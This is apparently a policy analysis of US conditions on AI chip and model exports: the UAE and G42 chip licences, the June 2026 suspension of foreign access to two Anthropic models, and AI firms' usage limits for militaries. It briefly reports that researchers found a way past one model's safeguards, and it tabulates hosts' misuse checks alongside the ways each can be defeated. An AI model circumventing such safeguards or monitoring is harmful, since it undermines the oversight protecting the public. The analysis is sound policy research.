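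During President Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced much larger plans: a technology framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. G42 was to lead construction with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The framework allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going directly to G42, as Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

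Licences came slowly. Six months after the visit, Microsoft had its approval but G42 was still waiting, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025). The article also reports Smith saying that Microsoft had been close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE. On 19 November 2025, G42 received permission for up to 35,000 chips, about a third of its yearly share under the framework. Middle East AI News reports that the first batch arrived in May 2026, presumably meaning the first under the framework, since Microsoft already had thousands of chips in the country.

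On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the licence requirement for an approved list of recipients, on terms set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The list includes all Emirati government agencies, among them the armed forces, as well as G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not qualify automatically. Other companies can apply, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days.

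| Date | Recipient | Chips allowed | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Cybersecurity, national security and other technology conditions |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Updated technology safeguards |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting requirements |
| July 2026 | Government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies | No stated limit | Every end user must be on the approved list; approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |

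These figures are for chips the United States has allowed, and the UAE may have received far fewer. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts of the campus, 4 per cent of the planned total, were "expected" in 2026.

Both the number of chips and the way they are supplied have changed. In 2024 the chips sat in data centres that Microsoft operated, and Microsoft could cut off a customer's access at any time. G42 and the Emirati government can now buy their own chips, which the United States cannot switch off.

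Saudi Arabia has received less favourable terms. Its state-backed company Humain got permission for the same number of chips as G42 on the same day, with the same general security and reporting requirements. Hours earlier, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). In October 2026 it announced a smaller programme with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips, starting that quarter. The July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licences, and the United States can reconsider its terms with each Saudi order. It can no longer do this for approved buyers in the UAE.

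### Evidence on security

The most detailed outside account of G42's security comes from the CSIS researchers, who toured one of its data centres with other American specialists in late 2024. They found no evidence against the companies' claim that G42's controls matched normal American commercial standards. G42's documents listed more than 100 voluntary controls from a US government catalogue, along with closer checks on customers that train frontier models. But the researchers could not judge how well G42 had carried out these measures, and they doubted whether commercial security would be enough against a foreign intelligence service.

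A G42 executive complained that complying with the controls had made the company's costs too high and that it was losing customers to competitors with looser rules. The cost of complying, C, was therefore significant even for security promises. G42 still complied while it waited for licences, which suggests that it valued access highly.

BIS judged the UAE favourably in July 2026, describing it as a regional leader in export controls and noting that BIS keeps an export control officer there. However, BIS published no audit results or chip counts, and it had other reasons to be generous. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* quotes Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, who objected that being a great partner against Iran did not prove that the UAE could keep a data centre secure.

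Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports that critics also worry that someone in the UAE could rent the computing power to China. Counting the chips in Abu Dhabi would not reveal this, so the November 2026 rule on remote access depends in this case on operators' own checks of their customers.

Guards and background checks protect chips from theft, but the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, showed that a supplier that places a large share of its computing power abroad also has to consider military attack. The assurances were not designed to address this danger. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Iran later named the Abu Dhabi campus as a possible target. Officials are now considering spreading the campus over several sites, putting some facilities underground and adding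 air defences, although G42 says work is progressing as planned.

The evidence on security is moderately encouraging. G42 made visible and expensive changes, and there is no public evidence that it has diverted American chips. But almost all the detailed information comes from the companies and governments that wanted the deal to succeed, and diversion through rented computing power would be hard for outsiders to detect.

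### Evidence on rights

The reported ban on surveillance is the only specific rights condition known in the arrangement. It applies to Microsoft's services and chips, so it may not cover chips that G42 buys elsewhere. The Federal Register notice of July 2026 contains no rights condition, although it gives Emirati government agencies direct access to AI chips.

The same notice also weakened an existing human rights check. The United States controls exports of some items, including police equipment, for "crime control" reasons. When exporters apply for a licence for such items, officials normally consider whether the buyer might use them to violate human rights. The notice made the UAE government eligible to receive some of these items without a licence, and exports made that way do not go through this review.

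It is also unclear who would detect a breach of the surveillance ban. The Defense Department's contractors reportedly look for security holes, and customer checks are meant to keep out Chinese buyers. Neither would reveal whether an Emirati agency was using an approved data centre to search dissidents' messages. Microsoft might notice unusual activity in its cloud, but it would have to accuse a company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

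G42's history supports this concern. Emirati authorities and the state-controlled company DarkMatter spent years hacking and monitoring journalists, activists and opponents of the government, according to a Wired investigation that CSIS cites. Their targets included Ahmed Mansoor, the country's best-known human rights defender, who has been in prison since 2017. DarkMatter was dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it.

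Human Rights Watch has reported continued repression since the Microsoft agreement. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court convicted 53 activists and other critics after a mass trial that the group called unfair, and sentenced 43 of them to life in prison. The authorities said the defendants had set up a terrorist organisation. Amnesty International reported in May 2025 that the UAE had almost certainly passed Chinese-made weapons to the Rapid Support Forces, a militia accused of atrocities in Sudan. The UAE denies arming the militia. If Amnesty is right, the case is also relevant to security, because the UAE passed on weapons it had imported.

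None of these reports shows that the UAE used American AI chips for repression, and the mass trial began before the Microsoft agreement. They do show that a serious ban on surveillance would require the Emirati government to give up a good deal, unlike its promise not to enrich uranium. Yet violations appear unlikely to be detected or punished.

### Did the bargain move the UAE away from China?

Supporters of conditional supply have a good case with G42. The company removed Chinese hardware before it received the chips it wanted, and conditions work best in that order. Emirati officials repeatedly told the CSIS delegation they were willing to separate from China in AI mainly because they thought the United States was ahead. China could not offer advanced chips in comparable numbers, so A, the value of the UAE's best alternative, was low.

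The effect on the rest of the country was much smaller. China remained the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion in non-oil trade in 2023 by Emirati estimates. The two countries' air forces trained together in Xinjiang in July 2024, three months after the Microsoft deal. One government strategist told CSIS that a complete break with China was "anathema". The United States had not asked for a complete break, but it was unclear exactly what the promise covered. Officials could say that they had stopped working with China on AI while state companies bought Huawei equipment for the networks that carry AI services.

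The United States was also vague about the reward. An Emirati official told CSIS that the government hesitated to separate further from China without knowing what would earn it a better position in the export control system. The UAE got that position in July 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) lists among its reasons the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and its support in the war with Iran. Another government could not tell from this how much it would gain by improving its own export controls if it had no wartime support or large investment fund to offer.

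Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained to Reuters in May 2024 that the executive branch had still not given Congress a comprehensive briefing on the Microsoft agreement. He was concerned that the agreement lacked the right safeguards against Chinese espionage. Legislators cannot judge whether terms are strict enough if they learn about them mainly from the company that benefits.

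Microsoft replies that it consulted members of Congress and staff from both parties and both chambers while drafting the agreement, and changed it in response. There is good reason to keep details of guard patrols and network defences secret, because they would help a thief, but that does not justify withholding the definition of surveillance, the penalties or the rules for sharing technology with armies. The agreement between Microsoft and G42 served some of the same purposes as a nuclear cooperation agreement, but did not go through the same review in Congress.

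### When the supplier needs the recipient

The UAE has given American companies and officials many reasons to keep supplying it with chips. BIS puts the country's investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, and an Emirati government site, UAE Perspectives (2026), describes a further $1.4 trillion framework. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Tahnoun also heads, was one of the first four funders of Stargate, OpenAI's American data centre project. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, covering uses from government permits to investment decisions. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, notes that funds from the region were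 meanwhile reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

This matters for q, the chance of punishment after detection. Let D be the harm to the supplier from letting the breach pass, and K the cost to the supplier of cutting access. A supplier that follows its own interests will punish only if:

D > K

Emirati investment raises K. In the earlier example with good monitoring, the recipient complied because the expected penalty of 12.8 exceeded its compliance cost of 10. If investment lowers q from 0.4 to 0.3, the expected penalty falls to 9.6 and the recipient breaches, even though monitoring is as good as before.

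The effect should be greatest for rights conditions. If G42 gave China access to thousands of advanced chips, D would be large for any American government, and K might not outweigh it. If an Emirati agency used the chips to track a dissident, the direct harm to the United States would be small. A recipient that has invested enough in the supplier's economy could therefore expect to be punished for giving China access to the chips, but not for using them to track dissidents.

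However, investment also gives the supplier leverage. Washington could freeze Emirati assets in the United States, and the UAE will depend more on American chips and software as it builds its economy around them. Microsoft executives told CSIS that they could "lock" the country into American technology. CSIS was sceptical, because G42 has skilled engineers and buys from several chip designers. But the designers it named, Cerebras and Qualcomm, are American and subject to the same export controls as Nvidia, so G42 would still depend on the US government if it switched to them.

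The record so far fits the idea that leverage has shifted, at least over the terms. The United States made the UAE wait for licences through most of 2025, even though the investments had already been promised. It then dropped the licence requirement eight months after the first approval for G42. The war explains part of the change, because the United States needed Emirati help against Iran. Emirati officials saw the opportunity and approached the White House about chips directly after the war began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Jerusalem Post.

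Some members of Congress suspect that the Trump family's business ties influenced the July 2026 decision. In 2025 MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a Trump family company, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that the decision "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest. Even without corruption, such ties make it harder for other recipients to believe that the United States rewards compliance.

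No one outside the two governments has yet seen how the United States would respond to a serious breach by G42. A smaller test is due on 6 April 2027, when the company's licence-free access expires. To keep it, G42 must become an American company by then or apply to BIS for a new approval. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become American, with mainly American owners. US authorities could then demand records and impose fines more easily, which would raise p. But the new owners would lose money if the United States cut G42 off, and they could lobby at home against a cutoff.

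## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the United States cut off foreign users' access to two of the most capable AI models without accusing those users of breaking any promise. It has not yet had to decide whether to cut off G42.

In April, Anthropic shared a model called Mythos with a small group of organisations through an invitation-only programme, Project Glasswing. Mythos was so good at finding flaws in software that Anthropic thought a general release too risky. Members of the programme used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. About 200 firms had access by early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the programme also reached water, power and health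 care organisations in more than 15 countries.

### From release to restoration

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners.

The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

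On 26 June, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, including their foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of these organisations, including federal agencies. The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about when they could have it.

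### Two accounts of the danger

The government feared that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that officials worried about military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concern. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

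Anthropic traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that the method was narrow and gave access to none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. In the company's tests, older and weaker models, including some from competitors, found the same software flaws. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

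If Anthropic's tests are right, blocking Fable 5 did little to stop an attacker, who could have used another model. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, and the government has not published its own evidence. Officials also had to act before they could know whether someone would turn a narrow method into a broader one.

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company made four further commitments:

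- to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with staff to help test them;
- to tell the government quickly about serious misuse or ways round the safeguards, and share the fixes for testing;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- to work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

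Some of these steps continued work Anthropic was already doing, and it is unclear which ones persuaded the government. The suspension helped produce safety commitments from the American supplier, but foreign users had no comparable way to earn their access back.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS normally uses to tell a particular company in confidence that it needs a licence for certain exports. BIS does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first, so a letter can take effect as soon as the company receives it.

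Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two legal grounds the department gave. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

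The letter also treated access to a hosted model as an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a request and receives an answer without seeing the model weights. BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

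The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this reply weak. The deemed export rule does not cover finished programs, even though engineers can also recover source code from them, with difficulty.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The department can restrict access again when it sees fit, so foreign users could face another sudden order (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

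### The executive order on early access

Ten days before the suspension, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that took a more cooperative approach. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process for testing their cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

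The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. The Commerce Department relied on other laws for its letter to Anthropic, but the letter in effect required a licence for a model already on sale. Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI initially limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-approved partners. Its participation was formally voluntary, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that disagreed with the government.

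By August the administration had finished the framework but did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. Officials had also not made clear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

### Foreign partners' access since June

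Anthropic and the administration resumed the expansion of Project Glasswing in July. Anthropic had earlier said the expansion would bring Mythos to 150 more organisations across more than 15 countries. It had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost the offer within days because of the order, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 1 July the European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos, although it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

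The EU was also preparing a technology dialogue with the United States that would cover frontier models. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". The Trump administration has long objected to Europe's AI rules, so the EU may have expected it to ask for weaker regulation in return for access. In most of the proposals to trade access for commitments, the recipient instead promises to regulate AI more strictly.

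In August, ministers from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand agreed to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models", according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

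Access to the most capable models for cybersecurity therefore depends on vetting by the company and, in practice, on the US government's consent. Partners are supposed to use Mythos to defend their systems, which is a condition on dangerous use, but the executive order adds no condition on rights. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a standard that would guarantee access to a foreign organisation that met it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the label "trusted partner" can stand for a political choice instead of a technical level of access. It asks who sets the levels of access and what an excluded organisation can do about its exclusion.

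Without such a standard, a government cannot estimate C, the cost of complying, or know which reforms would help it qualify. The rule on chips for the UAE at least names the approved recipients and states when G42's approval expires. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls on models, so that they apply similar standards instead of having rules imposed on them.

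### What a sudden cut-off does to incentives

Anthropic switched the models off on the day it received the order. When the United States withheld fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, the dispute took years to settle, and India kept the fuel it already had. A supplier of hosted models can threaten a much faster cutoff, and the recipient has no stock to fall back on.

But a threat deters breaches only if access depends on the recipient's behaviour. In the compliance model, the expected penalty for a breach shrinks as s, the risk of losing access without a breach, rises. For a temporary suspension, s can be measured as the share of the year's access that the recipient expects to lose, so one 19-day suspension a year gives an s of 19 ÷ 365, or about 0.05. In the example with good monitoring, this lowers the expected penalty from 12.8 to about 12.1, still above the compliance cost of 10. The recipient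 would stop complying only if it expected more than about 80 days of suspension a year.

This suggests that a short suspension does little harm by itself. But on 12 June, nobody could tell foreign users that the suspension would last 19 days. A recipient that sees a one-in-four chance of losing all of next year's access has an s of 0.25. The penalty is then 9.6, and complying is no longer worthwhile. Access may also matter far more on some days than on others. A hospital that loses its best defensive tool during a cyberattack loses much more than one day's share of the benefit.

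V − A also differed between the two models. A company that lost Fable 5 could use Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. The threat to withdraw Mythos 5 should therefore be much stronger.

Access to Mythos 5 is also easier to withdraw from a particular recipient. Anthropic could not sort Fable 5's users by nationality, so to obey an order aimed at foreigners it had to cut off its American customers as well. That gives the United States a reason not to repeat the threat. Glasswing partners have already been vetted, so Anthropic knows who they are. On 26 June, the government restored Mythos 5 to approved organisations while everyone else waited, and it could exclude a single country's organisations in the same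 way.

Business customers may prepare for the next suspension even if they never expect to break a rule. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every internal tool that could call the two models, check which foreign employees used them and prepare to move the work elsewhere. Once a company has a tested substitute, A is higher and its supplier has less leverage, including over promises unrelated to cybersecurity.

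### The G7 and the search for alternatives

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still off. Andrea Renda, research director at a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" about the unequal treatment of foreign users. Several delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Diplomats said the partners might be countries or companies.

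According to The National (2026), Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that shared access was in the interest of both Europe and the United States because they use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected. The leaders' joint statement asked officials to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. RUSI found that the meeting produced nothing conclusive on access. CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, warned that a trusted partners scheme would make access a privilege that Washington could remove at will.

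The suspension also strengthened the argument for European models. Regnier said it underlined "Europe's need for technological sovereignty", and Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, called for Europe to build its own frontier AI. The Commission's technological sovereignty package includes support for European AI tools and a proposed law to expand computing infrastructure. But the Commission had announced the package before the order, so the suspension can explain at most some of the later enthusiasm for it.

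In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI mentions the project as part of a wider push that it doubts will bring real independence. Such projects do not raise A until they produce a model that users would accept in place of an American one. They may affect bargaining earlier, because a government that expects to have its own model in a few years has less reason to accept lasting conditions now.

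In 2025, after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Microsoft tried to reassure European customers by promising to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. The promise gives customers a well-funded ally in court, but it concerns Microsoft's cloud and does not bind Anthropic. A lawsuit may also be too slow to help. The customer who sued over the June order filed 11 days after losing access, and the controls lasted less than three weeks.

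### The case that the system worked

The administration's defenders can point out that officials learned of a possible weakness in a very capable model, stopped its use, and allowed it back after the developer had strengthened its safeguards. Lutnick said he was withdrawing the controls after BIS had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A department spokesman stressed that the first clearance had taken only two weeks. Foreign users got Fable 5 back at the same time as Americans. They also had an interest in the precaution, since attackers could have used the model against European hospitals as easily as American ones.

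The quick reversal is some evidence that s is low. The suspension drew complaints from allies and disrupted American companies, which gave the United States reason to end it quickly. A recipient could reasonably conclude that the United States would not keep a popular model from its allies for long.

The weaker part of this defence is the claim that the suspension was needed. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government could perhaps have obtained the same improvements while the model stayed online. Defenders of the suspension might answer that Anthropic had already refused to withdraw the model voluntarily, and that it moved faster once the model was off the market.

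Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set a transparent process based on technical evidence. Such a process would help foreign recipients even if it led to as many suspensions. With published thresholds, they could estimate the risk of losing access and judge whether using the model more safely would reduce it. An appeal procedure could also let vetted foreign organisations argue for an exemption. In June, American operators of critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the government gave no public reason for treating a vetted foreign power company as a greater risk than an American one.

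## Company terms of use for armies and intelligence agencies

Few of the US government's conditions on chips and models protect people's rights, but AI companies write rights protections into their own contracts. Two companies have tried to enforce them against a government customer. In September 2025 Microsoft ended some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, and the department then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

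### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The Israeli ministry bought Microsoft's services on standard commercial terms. These require customers to keep AI under human oversight, and they prohibit uses that help with mass surveillance of civilians, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft said it had interviewed dozens of staff, hired an outside firm and found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft (2025) added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

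On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing intercepted phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The archive held up to 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of a later Guardian article. That is enough for about 280 million hours of calls at 64 kilobits a second, the rate of uncompressed telephone audio. The unit had reportedly turned to Microsoft because its own computers could not store the calls of a whole population.

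Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, but nobody involved opened the stored files because the company had promised not to look at customers' content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers instead read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

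On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. The ministry remained a customer for software, other Azure services, AI translation and cybersecurity. The digital rights group EFF complains that Microsoft has not explained exactly which services it suspended. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft also declined to tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the work to any of the hundreds of other Azure subscriptions the military holds.

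Unit 8200 seems to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Israeli military did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Israeli military officials had an obvious reason to play down any harm from the cut-off. They told local media that they had backed up the data and suffered no operational damage, according to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025).

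### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the terms. Anthropic's policy for defence customers was looser than its commercial one and let them, for example, analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The defence policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

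In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, including a limit on surveillance. That limit was narrower than Microsoft's because it protected only Americans, so it would not have stopped a US agency from recording the calls of a foreign population.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law had not anticipated this. He also argued that some uses of AI in weapons were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company had offered joint research to make such systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

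Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His under secretary, Emil Michael, warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Michael later told the court that Anthropic had suggested officials could phone it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. An officer who needs an answer within minutes could hardly accept that arrangement. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational control beyond its usage policy.

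At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

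Hegseth could do without Anthropic partly because, as he told its representatives, the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater". He apologised for the message in a statement published by Anthropic. RUSI observes that OpenAI, Google and others mostly kept quiet and sought their own agreements, and that without a shared standard each developer has to negotiate alone. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, did file a brief supporting Anthropic.

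### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism of the government, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the first law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The Pentagon had continued negotiating after the designation, and Michael wrote to Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here". Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

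The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September it voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

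Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. The litigation is about how the government may respond to a supplier's refusal, and neither court had to decide what Anthropic could do if the Pentagon broke an agreed limit.

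### What a host can check

A company that runs a customer's data or AI model on its own computers has four main ways to look for misuse:

| Check | What it can show | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Which organisation holds the account | A contractor or another agency that opens the account |
| Billing records | How much storage and computing the customer buys, where, and which services it uses | Legitimate work that produces a similar bill |
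| Usage patterns | Sudden growth, constant uploads, heavy use of transcription | Work split between accounts or suppliers |
| Automated review of content | Requests or answers that appear to break the rules | Encryption, classified networks, promises not to look |

Microsoft knew who its customer was and how much storage it bought, but couldn't tell from this what was stored. An archive of satellite images could also take up 8,000 terabytes. To find out, the company needed to see the files or hear from someone who knew what was in them.

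Automated review works best when a single request reveals its purpose, as a request for help with making a pathogen might. Mass surveillance is harder to recognise. A request to translate one phone call looks the same whether the agency has a warrant for one suspect or records everyone in a city. To tell the difference, the software would have to compare many requests and have information about whose calls they were. Similarly, a request for Claude to identify a vehicle in a photograph might not show whether a person would check the answer before anyone fired.

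Confidentiality is partly a commercial promise, since hospitals, banks and foreign governments would be reluctant to use a cloud whose owner read their files whenever a newspaper made an accusation. A supplier could write an exception into the contract, for instance by letting an independent auditor with a security clearance inspect an account after a credible allegation. The changes Microsoft announced at the end of its investigation include no such exception. The Decoder points out that nobody ever examined what the military data contained.

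AI companies cannot monitor how their models are used on classified networks. The version of Claude that Anthropic built for national security work records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores, and the system cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot change or shut down a model once the government has deployed it. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before use, without Anthropic's supervision. Anthropic is therefore closer to a supplier that has handed over model weights than to one that offers hosted access.

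Similarly, if a customer encrypts files before uploading them and keeps the key, the host can see their size but not read them. An AI model normally needs decrypted data, so encryption hides stored files better than it hides their analysis. Some newer chips can also hide the analysis by processing data in a protected area that the host cannot read.

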